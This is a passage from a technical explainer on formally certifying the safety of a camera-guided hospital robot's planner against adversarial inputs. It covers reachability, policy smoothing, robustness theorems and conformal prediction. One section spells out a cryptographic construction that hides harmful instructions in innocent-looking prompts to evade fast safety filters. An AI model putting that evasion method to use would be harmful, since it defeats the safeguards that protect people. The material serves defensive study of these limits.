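A certificate for an image, an instruction or both covers a single decision, but the delivery robot makes hundreds on its way to Ward 4. It works in a closed loop, where each action changes what the camera records next. A proof about the whole delivery therefore has to cover both the planner's commands and how the robot and the people around it move.

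### Why certified frames do not add up to a certified run

Suppose the hospital records a delivery and certifies the right command on every recorded frame, with an ℓ2 radius of 1.23. On the next delivery, an attacker alters one frame by more than that, and the robot rolls half a metre forward when it should have stopped. Its camera now views the corridor from a position that is not in the recording. Every later frame differs from its recorded counterpart by far more than 1.23, so none of the remaining certificates applies, even if the attacker does nothing else. The certificates can also stop applying without an attack, for example if a nurse walks a different way through the corridor.

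An attacker who can act on every frame can also choose each alteration based on how the robot has responded so far, and save their effort for the moments when an error is most dangerous. A wrong "forward" does little harm in an empty corridor but can injure someone at the junction.

The robot could instead certify each frame as it arrives. With randomized smoothing, keeping the sampling risk low over a whole run reduces the certified radius only slightly. For 500 decisions, cutting the risk per frame from 0.001 to 2 × 10⁻⁵ lowers the limit on the total risk from 0.5 to 0.01 and shrinks the radius for 1,000 unanimous copies from 1.23 to 1.15. Computing time is a bigger problem, because at the 38 seconds per certificate that Seferis and colleagues measured, 500 decisions would take more than five hours instead of about four minutes.

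Faster computers would not solve the problem of unforeseen states. A certificate for the current frame does not guarantee that the next frame will get one. If each frame had a 99% chance of a certificate, independently of the others, only 0.7% of runs with 500 decisions would be certified throughout. To rule out a bad run in advance, engineers have to work out which states the robot could reach.

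### Reachability analysis

For each step, reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could be in. If none of these sets includes a forbidden state, the run is safe.

Take a robot that approaches a patient who is standing still and should stop one metre away. At each step it estimates the distance, subtracts one metre and moves forward by half of the result. (If the result is negative, it backs away.) When the true distance is d and the estimate is wrong by e, the new distance is

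d − (d + e − 1)/2 = d/2 + 1/2 − e/2.

Suppose the robot starts between 4 and 5 metres away and its estimate is never wrong by more than 0.2 metres. After one step the distance is between 2.4 and 3.1 metres, and after two it is between 1.6 and 2.15. The lower limit keeps falling towards 0.8 metres but never drops below it, so the robot stays at least 0.8 metres from the patient however long it runs.

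This calculation is exact because a single formula describes the whole step. When a neural network chooses the movement, a verifier has to bound the network's output and combine that bound with the robot's motion. The table shows the result of doing this with plain intervals, which treat the distance and the movement as unrelated.

| Step | True range of distances (m) | Range from plain intervals (m) |
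|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| 1 | 2.4 to 3.1 | 1.9 to 3.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 to 2.15 | 0.5 to 3.25 |
| 3 | 1.2 to 1.68 | −0.73 to 3.6 |

After three steps, the interval calculation cannot rule out a collision that is impossible. It subtracts the longest movement from the shortest distance, although the robot makes its longest movements only when it is far away. Bound propagation through a single network has the same weakness, but in a closed loop each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. In this example, the range of possible distances widens at each step by half its current width plus 0.2 metres. Verification tools limit this growth by tracking how the quantities depend on one another and by splitting the starting set into smaller pieces.

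### What the tools could handle in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of tools that verify physical systems under automatic control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's results for systems with neural network controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. No controller had more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs, and each received the system's state directly rather than a camera image. The table shows a selection of the results.

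| System | State variables | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 50 | Four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | Two tools proved it, in 135 and 412 seconds |
| Same robot, trained on sets of states | 4 | 30 | Four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Quadrotor holding its altitude | 12 | 50 | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
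| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No tool proved it |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 500 | One tool proved it, for a smaller starting set |

The obstacle benchmark is the closest to the delivery robot. It has two controllers of the same size, an ordinary one trained on single points and one trained on whole sets of possible states. The tool CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and about 2 seconds to verify the other. As with image classifiers, training can make a network much easier to verify.

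The cart has four state variables, but its controller makes 500 decisions in ten seconds. CORA could verify the controller only after the range of every starting variable was cut to 40% of its intended width, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting set. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the computed sets too loose. The spacecraft benchmark also has few variables, and its simulated runs look stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time".

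Timing assumptions can also change the verification result. The tool immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously, whereas the real controllers update at fixed intervals. Under immrax's assumption, a pendulum controller that the three other tools had proved correct fails its specification.

Progress since 2025 has been mostly in speed. The organisers reused the previous year's benchmarks, and the tools settled essentially the same ones.

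### A network in place of the camera

In the distance example, the robot's estimate had a known error limit. A real robot gets its estimate from camera images, so a proof requires a description of which images the camera could record in each state. Nobody can write that description as a formula, but a neural network can learn an approximation.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used this idea for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A camera on the wing supplies images to a small network, which estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far its heading is off. A fixed formula then sets the steering angle. The proof takes four steps:

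1. Train an image generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two free numbers for other variation, such as how much of a painted dash is visible.
2. Connect the generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs, compared with the 128 pixel values that the controller receives.
3. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, use a verifier to bound the steering angle over all permitted values of the free numbers.
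4. Use these bounds in a reachability analysis.

The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway wherever it starts on it, provided its heading error is reasonably small. If the error is below ten degrees, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

This required heavy simplification. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the original images were 200 by 360 pixels in colour, while the controller takes greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. Katz and colleagues also replaced their first generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

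The proof assumes that the generator can produce every image the real camera might record. Katz and colleagues did not expect it to reproduce even the training images exactly, so they assessed the approximation by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest one the generator could produce. The proof does not cover any real image that the generator cannot reproduce exactly. They also narrowed the range of the free numbers because the generator often produced faulty images at the edges of that range. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of simulated runway, and none showed an attack. Nothing in this training would lead the generator to produce an image of a sticker placed on the tarmac as an attack, so the guarantee does not cover one.

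### Emergency braking

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the approach to a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the controller makes 20 decisions a second for about 12 seconds. The starting states cover distances of 0 to 60 metres and speeds of 0 to 30 metres per second, divided into 10,000 cells.

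With grey images and an existing generator, the earlier method from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* had left 38% of the cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a collision in each of the other 3,464. The controller could not have prevented most of those collisions, because even full braking in the model cannot stop the car in time from about 32% of the starting states.

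The verifier decided many of the difficult cells by computing forwards to find the states reachable at an intermediate step, then backwards from the collision to find every state that could lead to it. If the two sets do not overlap, no collision is possible. The proofs took 1,043 hours on an H100 graphics card, nearly all spent on cells that the earlier method had left undecided.

For colour images, they trained a new generator whose free numbers represent physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can more easily tell what range of conditions the guarantee covers. In 550 hours they decided 82% of the cells, and most of the rest were still queued for analysis.

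These colour results use a perception network without attention. Proofs take longer for a network with attention, as the next table shows for a budget of ten hours.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Large, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

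The most accurate network is the hardest to verify. It is still about 4,000 times smaller than OpenVLA, and each of the delivery robot's frames contains 49 times as many values as one of these colour images.

Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera. They trained and tested it on simulated frames, and it reproduced unseen frames better than earlier generators. A more faithful generator makes the assumption more plausible, but a guarantee about a real car would still require a proven limit on the generator's error.

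### Contracts for perception error

A proof can also leave images out altogether and assume a limit on the perception system's error. In the distance example, the limit was 0.2 metres. Researchers call such an assumption a perception contract. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function that gives, for each true state, a set of permitted estimates. The contract has to meet two conditions:

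- **Conformance:** in every state and environment covered, the perception system's estimate lies in the permitted set.
- **Correctness:** the controller keeps the system safe whenever each estimate lies in the permitted set, even if an adversary picks the worst one.

Together the two conditions prove that the real system is safe. The correctness proof doesn't involve the perception network, so the network can be any size. For the robot approaching the patient, a contract with error limit E keeps the distance above 1 − E metres. If the robot must never come within 0.5 metres, the contract can allow errors of up to 0.5 metres.

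This moves the difficulty into conformance. Li and colleagues studied an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates, with perception systems that they describe as far beyond what network verifiers can handle. They therefore estimated conformance from samples. If a share p̂ of n random samples conforms, then with confidence 1 − δ the true share is at least

p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

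Reducing this margin to one percentage point at 99.9% confidence takes about 34,500 labelled samples, and reducing it to a tenth of a point takes about 3.5 million. The proof needs conformance in every state, but sampling can only show conformance in most of them. Even if the true share of conforming states is 99.9%, a run of 500 frames would contain 0.5 violations on average.

The estimate also applies only to the distribution the samples came from. An attacker chooses frames deliberately, so a sticker that makes a nurse look five metres further away can break a contract that held in every test.

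Contracts are more useful for finding the conditions under which a system is safe. Li and colleagues' algorithm starts with a wide range of environments and narrows it until the correctness proof succeeds or a counterexample appears. For the landing system, it found that a low sun could make the landing unsafe. For the delivery robot, the same approach would mean computing the set of situations S in the formula instead of guessing it.

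### Using a contract while the robot moves

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses the contract to calculate all the true states that could have produced a given estimate. The controller then acts on the most dangerous one. If the delivery robot estimates that a nurse is 3 metres away and the contract allows an error of 0.2 metres, it acts as if the nurse were 2.8 metres away.

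Miao and colleagues tested the correction on simulated cars that follow a lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead, in several kinds of weather. It kept the system safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios where the original became unsafe, and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 failures to contracts that did not fully match the real perception errors. They had learned the contracts from data, so the conformance assumption that the safety argument depends on probably failed in those cases.

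A vision-language planner is harder to fit into this scheme because it outputs commands rather than distances. The hospital could write a contract such as "whenever a person is within two metres, the planner outputs 'stop'". It might be easy to prove safety from that contract, but proving that the planner satisfies it would mean showing that the VLM recognises every person in every scene, whatever signs are on the wall.

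### Policy smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify the outcome of a run even if some decisions in it change. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) proved this for agents that learn from rewards. Earlier certificates guaranteed that each action stayed the same, so a single uncertified step could leave the total reward without a guarantee.

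The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation and acts on the result. The guarantee concerns how often runs succeed under noise, so the agent doesn't need a vote, and the computing time per decision stays almost the same.

The attacker has one budget B for the whole run. If they alter the frames by ℓ2 distances r₁, r₂ and so on, then √(r₁² + r₂² + …) must not exceed B. They can divide the budget as they like and choose each alteration based on everything that has happened so far.

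The attacker's freedom to adapt during a run breaks the ordinary smoothing proof, which assumes that the attack shifts all noisy copies of an image by the same fixed amount. The agent's actions can reveal the noise it received in earlier frames, and the attacker can use this to choose the next shift. The noisy observations then no longer follow a simple bell curve around a shifted centre.

Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting does not worsen the bound. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so in the worst case only the size of the remaining budget matters, not where the attacker spends it. They show step by step that the bound for any adaptive attack is no worse than the bound for an attacker who spends the whole budget on one value in the first frame. That reduces the problem to a single shifted bell curve. If a run succeeds with probability p under noise alone, it succeeds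 under attack with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The table applies this to a robot that completes 99% of its deliveries under noise with σ = 0.5.

| Attack budget for the whole run | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 1.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 5% |

These budgets are small for a long run. A budget of 1 spread evenly over 500 frames allows an ℓ2 change of 0.045 per frame. An attack that changes every value of every frame by 4/255 needs a budget of about 136. Separate certificates with a radius of 1.15 on all 500 frames would cover a combined budget of up to 25.7, but would take the five hours of computation.

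### What policy smoothing has certified

Kumar and colleagues tested agents on four simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, and playing the Atari games Pong and Freeway. The Atari agents received 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images. For each task, they used 10,000 noisy runs to compute a 95% confidence lower bound on the average reward.

In the pole task and a one-point version of Pong, the reward guaranteed against every attack within certain budgets was higher than an undefended agent's reward under a real attack. A point in Pong takes about 100 steps, so the guarantee is meaningful for a short sequence of image-based decisions.

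The certificate did not extend to a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has 21 points. It has to allow for environments where one early mistake ruins everything that follows, whereas a mistake in Pong usually loses one point. The budget an attacker needs grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the agent's tolerance for noise stays the same. Kumar and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible without further assumptions about the task, using a game in which the first action decides the whole reward. A delivery is somewhere between these cases, since the robot can recover from a wrong turn but not from a collision.

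Later work has extended the method. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average total reward when the attacker alters observations or actions, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to have larger certified radii.

On a physical robot, the 10,000 runs would also take about four weeks of continuous driving at four minutes each, and the result would apply only to deliveries under the same conditions. A simulator would be faster, but the certificate would then depend on how closely the simulator matches the hospital. The threat model also excludes printed signs and people who block the way, because it covers only small changes to the digital frames.

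### From games to VLAs

*VISION-SLS* (2026), which presents a method for safe control from learned visual representations, describes a general trade-off in which learned policies scale to complex camera-based tasks but are hard to certify, while methods with guarantees mostly handle simple, low-dimensional systems or have to separate estimating the state from choosing the action. CertVLA, the masking defence for robot arms, comes closer to a guarantee for VLAs because it checks every decision in a run, but its published figures cover only runs under particular attacks.

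Policy smoothing could certify whole runs of a VLA without new theory, because its theorem makes no assumptions about the policy's design. It treats the model, its memory and the robot's surroundings as one black box.

Such a certificate would probably cover only very small attacks. OpenVLA completed about 75% of its simulated tasks under random noise of up to 4/255. If it did equally well under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4/255, the theorem would guarantee a success rate of at least 50% only up to a budget of 0.0106 for the entire run. An attacker would exceed that budget by changing one colour value of one pixel by three levels in a single frame. Retraining the model to work under heavier noise would raise the limit, but even with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a 99% success rate, the budget for the same guarantee would be only 1.16.

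## Which of the obstacles are proved to be unavoidable?

OpenVLA's attack budgets under policy smoothing are tiny because the model tolerates little noise, and a better model could raise them. But several theorems describe limits that better training or faster computers would not remove. Each theorem applies to the delivery robot only if its assumptions about the data, the model or the attacker hold in the corridor.

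### A task where accuracy costs robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. In a robot version of the task, the right command is equally likely to be "stop" or "forward". One strong cue in the frame, valued at +1 or −1, indicates the right command 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 faint cues, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +0.03 when the robot should stop and −0.03 when it should go forward.

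A single faint cue is almost useless, but the average of the faint cues is centred on 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can shift every value by 0.06 can move that centre to −0.03, which makes the sign right only 0.13% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong cue.

Let p be the reliability of the strong cue. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under this attack of at most

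δ × p / (1 − p).

When the strong cue is correct with probability p = 0.95, a planner that is right on 99% of ordinary frames is right on at most 19% of attacked ones. If the planner is right on 96% of ordinary frames, the limit for attacked frames is 76%. A planner that uses only the strong cue is right on 95% of ordinary frames and 95% of attacked ones.

The proof depends on frames where the strong cue disagrees with the faint ones. Without an attack, these make up 5% of frames, and the faint cues are right. Under attack, they make up 95%, and the strong cue is right. The planner cannot tell whether it is under attack, so it must treat disagreements the same way in both cases. If it may be wrong on only 1% of frames without an attack, it can follow the strong cue in at most a fifth of the disagreements. Under attack, it therefore correctly follows the strong cue in at most 19% of all frames.

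More training data would not help, because the conflict is built into the task. It is less clear whether classifying real images involves the same conflict. When Tsipras and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images altered by up to 4/255, its accuracy under attack rose from 0.08% to 57.8%, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 92.2% to 86.5%. These results fit the theorem, but imperfect training methods could produce the same pattern.

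### How far apart are real classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that training causes the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one of a different class, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The table leaves out a few duplicated or very noisy images.

| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between classes |
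|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In every dataset, the gap between classes is more than twice the attack limit. Yang and colleagues prove that if classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to every change smaller than r. This classifier gives each image the label of the class with the nearest possible member. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others, so a change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, and its label stays the same. The theorem does not apply to the constructed task, whose classes overlap because bell curves have no end.

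The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but building it would require knowing every possible image of each class. In practice, robust training generalises poorly. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the main comparison correctly classified about 91% of attacked training images but only 48.6% of attacked test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, raised accuracy on attacked test images to 52.3%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalisation and stresses the amount of training data.

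A planner's commands are harder to separate than image classes such as cats and dogs. For example, a hospital robot's planner might have to output "stop" when a nurse is within two metres and "forward" otherwise. If the nurse steps back slowly, the correct command changes between two nearly identical frames, and no planner can be both correct and robust on both. The hospital can remove this conflict by accepting either command in a band around two metres. The band must be wide enough that frames where only "stop" is acceptable are at least 2r from frames where only "forward" is, where r is the radius of the robustness guarantee. This is another reason to guarantee a safe action instead of an unchanged output.

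### What high-dimensional geometry implies

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, looked for limits that apply to every classifier. They treat an image as a point in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. In a high-dimensional cube, any region that fills at least half the volume comes close to almost every point, a type of result called an isoperimetric inequality. If a planner answers "stop" on at most half of all possible images, the images with other answers fill at least half the cube, so most "stop" images are close to an image that gets a different answer.

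Let U be the highest density of a class's images, relative to images spread evenly over the cube. Shafahi and colleagues prove that a random image from the class is either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an image with another answer, with a probability of at least

1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. The cube for the robot's frames has a diagonal of 388, so a distance of 1 is very short.

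However, U = 1 describes images of pure noise. If corridor images kept every pixel value within half of its range, U would be 2 to the power of 150,528, and the formula would give no guarantee for ε below about 129, which is equivalent to changing every value by 85/255. Real corridor images are probably far more concentrated. For ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, the formula gives no information even for pure noise.

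High resolution is not the cause of fragility. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. They prove that the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly b, as do the distances between images. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to attack than classifiers for enlarged digits, although the two datasets have almost the same number of values per image (3,072 and 3,136). They suggest that the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images is largely responsible.

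The theorem also assumes that the classifier labels every point in the cube, so it does not cover a planner that may abstain, although an attacker can then force abstentions. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers networks with random weights, which differ greatly from a trained planner.

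### How large a smooth network must be

A network with a small Lipschitz constant is easy to certify, but it may need to be very large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a network with p parameters and n training examples of d values each. They assume that the labels contain some random noise and that the network fits them more closely than the noise level, so it has partly memorised them. Its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of the order of

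√(nd / p),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how closely it fits. Distances here are scaled so that typical images lie about 1 apart. Fitting the labels at all takes roughly n parameters, which leaves a constant of the order of √d, or about 388 for the robot's frames. Reducing it to the order of 1 takes about nd parameters.

The proof first bounds the chance that a single function fits random labels. On high-dimensional data that satisfy an isoperimetric condition, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so a function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of matching the labels, p must be at least nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

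With a million independent training frames, nd is about 150 billion, roughly 20 times OpenVLA's parameter count. But pixels in real images depend on each other, and Bubeck and Sellke expect the effective dimension to be much lower. If it were 100 times lower, the requirement would fall to 1.5 billion parameters, which OpenVLA already exceeds. Their estimate for ImageNet, which they call highly speculative, is 10 to 100 billion parameters. LipNeXt has two billion, so its size may be one reason for its modest certified accuracy.

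The universal law of robustness sets a minimum size for smooth networks that fit noisy labels closely. Developers could meet that minimum with a larger model, or avoid it by stopping training before the fit becomes that close. The law also concerns only how steep the network is at its steepest point in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data and still be almost flat on average, so the law does not rule out good certificates on most frames. A larger model is not guaranteed to be robust, however. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites a family of simple models that remains fragile at every size.

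The bound also depends on assumptions about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetric condition for models with bounded weights, but the bound then loses the factor d and falls to the order of √(n/p). The original law also requires independent examples, whereas successive frames from a delivery resemble each other. Peter proves the same rate for frames from a stationary Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one and whose overall statistics stay constant, provided the errors in the labels are still independent. This extends the law to training data recorded in sequence, but not to cases where the planner's own commands determine the next frame.

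### Prompts that a fast filter cannot detect

Engineers often use a separate filter to screen instructions before they reach the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, this fails when the filter runs much faster than the model. Starting from any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, they construct a modified model and a source of harmful prompts for it that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones.

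The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that its creator can shorten but everybody else has to do step by step. Suppose the task is to square 2 ten times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Somebody who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. They divide the full exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder 4 and compute 2⁴ = 16. With a number too large for anyone else to factor, the creator can make the puzzle take as long as they like. The attack then has three steps:

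1. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted text together look like random bits.
2. A language model normally uses random bits to choose among plausible next words. The attacker supplies these bits instead, so the result reads like an ordinary prompt.
3. The modified model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

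A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle finds only text with the same statistics as innocent text. The proof assumes that people who cannot factor the number have no shortcut to solving the puzzle. This assumption is standard in cryptography but unproved.

The speed difference between the filter and the model is realistic. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes filters that must decide quickly and with little computation. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) explicitly require the filter to use substantially less computation than the model. A hospital could pay for a slower filter, but Ball and colleagues also prove versions of their result for attackers who share a secret key with the model or use its public key. In those versions, even a filter slower than the model fails if it cannot break the encryption.

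The assumption that the model has been modified is much stronger, and Ball and colleagues concede that the modified model's behaviour is contrived. An ordinary VLM has no routine for extracting puzzles from word choices. The theorem therefore matters most to a hospital that cannot trust whoever supplied the model. The prompt also needs enough room for the hidden message. Choosing each of the robot's 11 words from two options gives 11 bits, but a secure puzzle needs more than a thousand bits.

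Quanta Magazine's headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes beyond the theorem, which shows that fast filters cannot protect some models. The conference version of the paper has a more modest title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check a model's output, but they note that such a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a simple check of replies against a list of known secrets allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually broke. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that harm in the output theorem depends on the output alone. The delivery robot's "forward" is harmful only if somebody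 is in the way, so the theorem does not describe the robot's main danger.

### An information bound for VLAs

In *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, Tai proved a bound specifically for VLAs. The bound uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty about a variable. For four equally likely commands, it is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

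Let X be the original frame, δ the attacker's change and X̃ the altered frame. A\* is the expert's action, A the model's action on the original frame and Ã its action on the altered one. The theorem is

I(A\*; A) + [I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ)] ≤ H(A\*) + I(X; X̃).

Tai calls the first term capability and the bracket robustness. The proof has two steps:

1. The model's action cannot reveal more about the expert's action than there is to know, so I(A\*; A) ≤ H(A\*).
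2. The model computes A from X and Ã from X̃. Processing data cannot create information, so I(A; Ã) ≤ I(X; X̃). Subtracting I(A; δ), which is never negative, can only lower the left side.

Adding the two inequalities gives the theorem, but one inequality limits only capability and the other limits only robustness. If a robot can carry at most 5 kilograms and travel at most 7 kilometres, the two numbers never add up to more than 12, but this does not mean that a heavier load shortens the journey. To prove a trade-off, Tai would have to show that no policy can reach both upper bounds at once.

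Tai proves that, in a simple case where the disturbance is independent of the image, a policy can reach the ceilings for capability and robustness together. Suppose the robot meets four equally likely scenes, one per command, and the disturbance never makes one scene look like another. A planner that always gives the right command scores 1.39 nats for capability and 1.39 for robustness, which uses the whole budget of 2.77. Tai's conclusion that "robustness is never free" therefore does not follow from the theorem.

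The definition of robustness is also unusual because it measures how well the original commands can be recovered from the altered ones. If one fixed disturbance swapped "stop" and "forward" on every frame, the planner would get the highest possible score while always being wrong, since the original commands could be recovered exactly. A planner that always stops would score zero, although no attack could change its output.

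The measurements show no sign of a trade-off either. OpenVLA's capability and robustness on LIBERO totalled about 7.8 nats, while the budget was 5,996 nats for attacks of 2/255 and 2,914 for 16/255. Tai summarises the slack, or unused budget, as about 1,000 nats, but it is between 2,906 and 5,988 in the detailed results. With so much slack, the lack of violations in the experiments is little evidence of the bound's practical value. In a comparison of the undefended model with four defences, the listed capability was always 7.54 nats, while robustness varied from 0.08 to 1.49.

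A tighter version replaces the image with the output of OpenVLA's image encoder, which reduces the budget for attacks of 8/255 to 86–142 nats. Tai reports that capability uses 5–9% of this budget. That range assumes 7.5 nats for all four LIBERO suites, but the 2.68 nats measured for the suite of long tasks would be only about 2% of the budget. The smaller budget also depends on the encoder and the defence, so it is no longer a universal ceiling. For sequences of actions, Tai sums the same inequality over the steps, which keeps the two ceilings separate.

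### Sorting the theorems

The table groups these results, and three from earlier sections, by how widely they apply.

| Scope | Result | Main way to avoid the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst cases | Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete | Train networks that are easy to verify |
| Worst cases | Accuracy can require fragile cues | Work with well-separated classes |
| Worst cases | Fast filters can miss harmful prompts | Use a model without hidden decoding |
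| Particular methods | Vote shares certify only small ℓ∞ changes | Use more information about the model |
| Any classifier, given certain data | Evenly spread images lie near a boundary | Real images are concentrated |
| Any smooth model, given certain data | Closely fitting noisy labels takes many parameters | Use a larger model or a looser fit |
| Any planner | The VLA information bound | None, but current models are far below it |
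| Any planner | Robustness to a change that alters the right answer causes errors | Change the threat model or specification |

The filter theorem also belongs partly with the results on particular methods, because it does not apply to defences that inspect the model's weights.

The last row is the most important for the delivery robot, and it needs no assumption about how the planner works. If an attacker can make two situations produce the same input, and no command is acceptable in both, the planner will fail in at least one of them. The stop sign hidden by a patch and the order changed from "Ward 4" to "Ward 5" are both examples. A planner that chooses at random would still fail at least half the time in one of the two situations. The designers can exclude the attack, add another source of information, or make sure that one command, such as stopping, is acceptable in both situations.

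## What do statistical guarantees from calibration data cover?

If nobody can prove that a planner chooses correctly in every situation, the hospital may accept a weaker guarantee, such as a set of possible commands that includes the right one at least 85% of the time. Conformal prediction can provide this for any model, however inaccurate, using a few hundred past cases with known answers. The robot can act when the set contains one command and ask a person when it contains several.

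### From 400 past cases to a threshold

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration cases separate from the training data. Suppose the hospital collects 400 new corridor frames and a nurse labels each with the right command. The procedure then has three steps:

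1. Score every past case. The planner gives each of its four commands a probability, and the score is 1 minus the probability of the right command. A high score means that the planner was badly wrong.
2. Sort the n scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the accepted error rate. With 400 cases and an error rate of 15%, 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, so the threshold is the 341st smallest score.
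3. For a new frame, score each command as if it were the right one, and output every command whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.78, a command stays in the set when the planner gives it a probability of at least 22%. If the planner gives 55% to "stop", 25% to "left", 15% to "forward" and 5% to "right" for a frame, the set is {stop, left}, and the robot asks for help.

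The proof's only assumption is that the 400 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 401 cases is equally likely. If no scores tie, the score of the new frame's right command is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 401. The set contains the right command exactly when that rank is 341 or lower, which has a probability of 341/401, or 85.04%.

The proof does not depend on how good the planner is. A planner that guessed at random would reach the same coverage (the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer), but its sets would be too large to be useful.

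The 85% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For one fixed set of 400 cases, the true coverage typically differs from 85% by about two percentage points. To be 99% confident that its own 400 cases give at least 85%, the hospital must use the 357th smallest score. Very low error rates need far more data. An error rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 cases, because with fewer, the procedure must always output every command.

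### KnowNo

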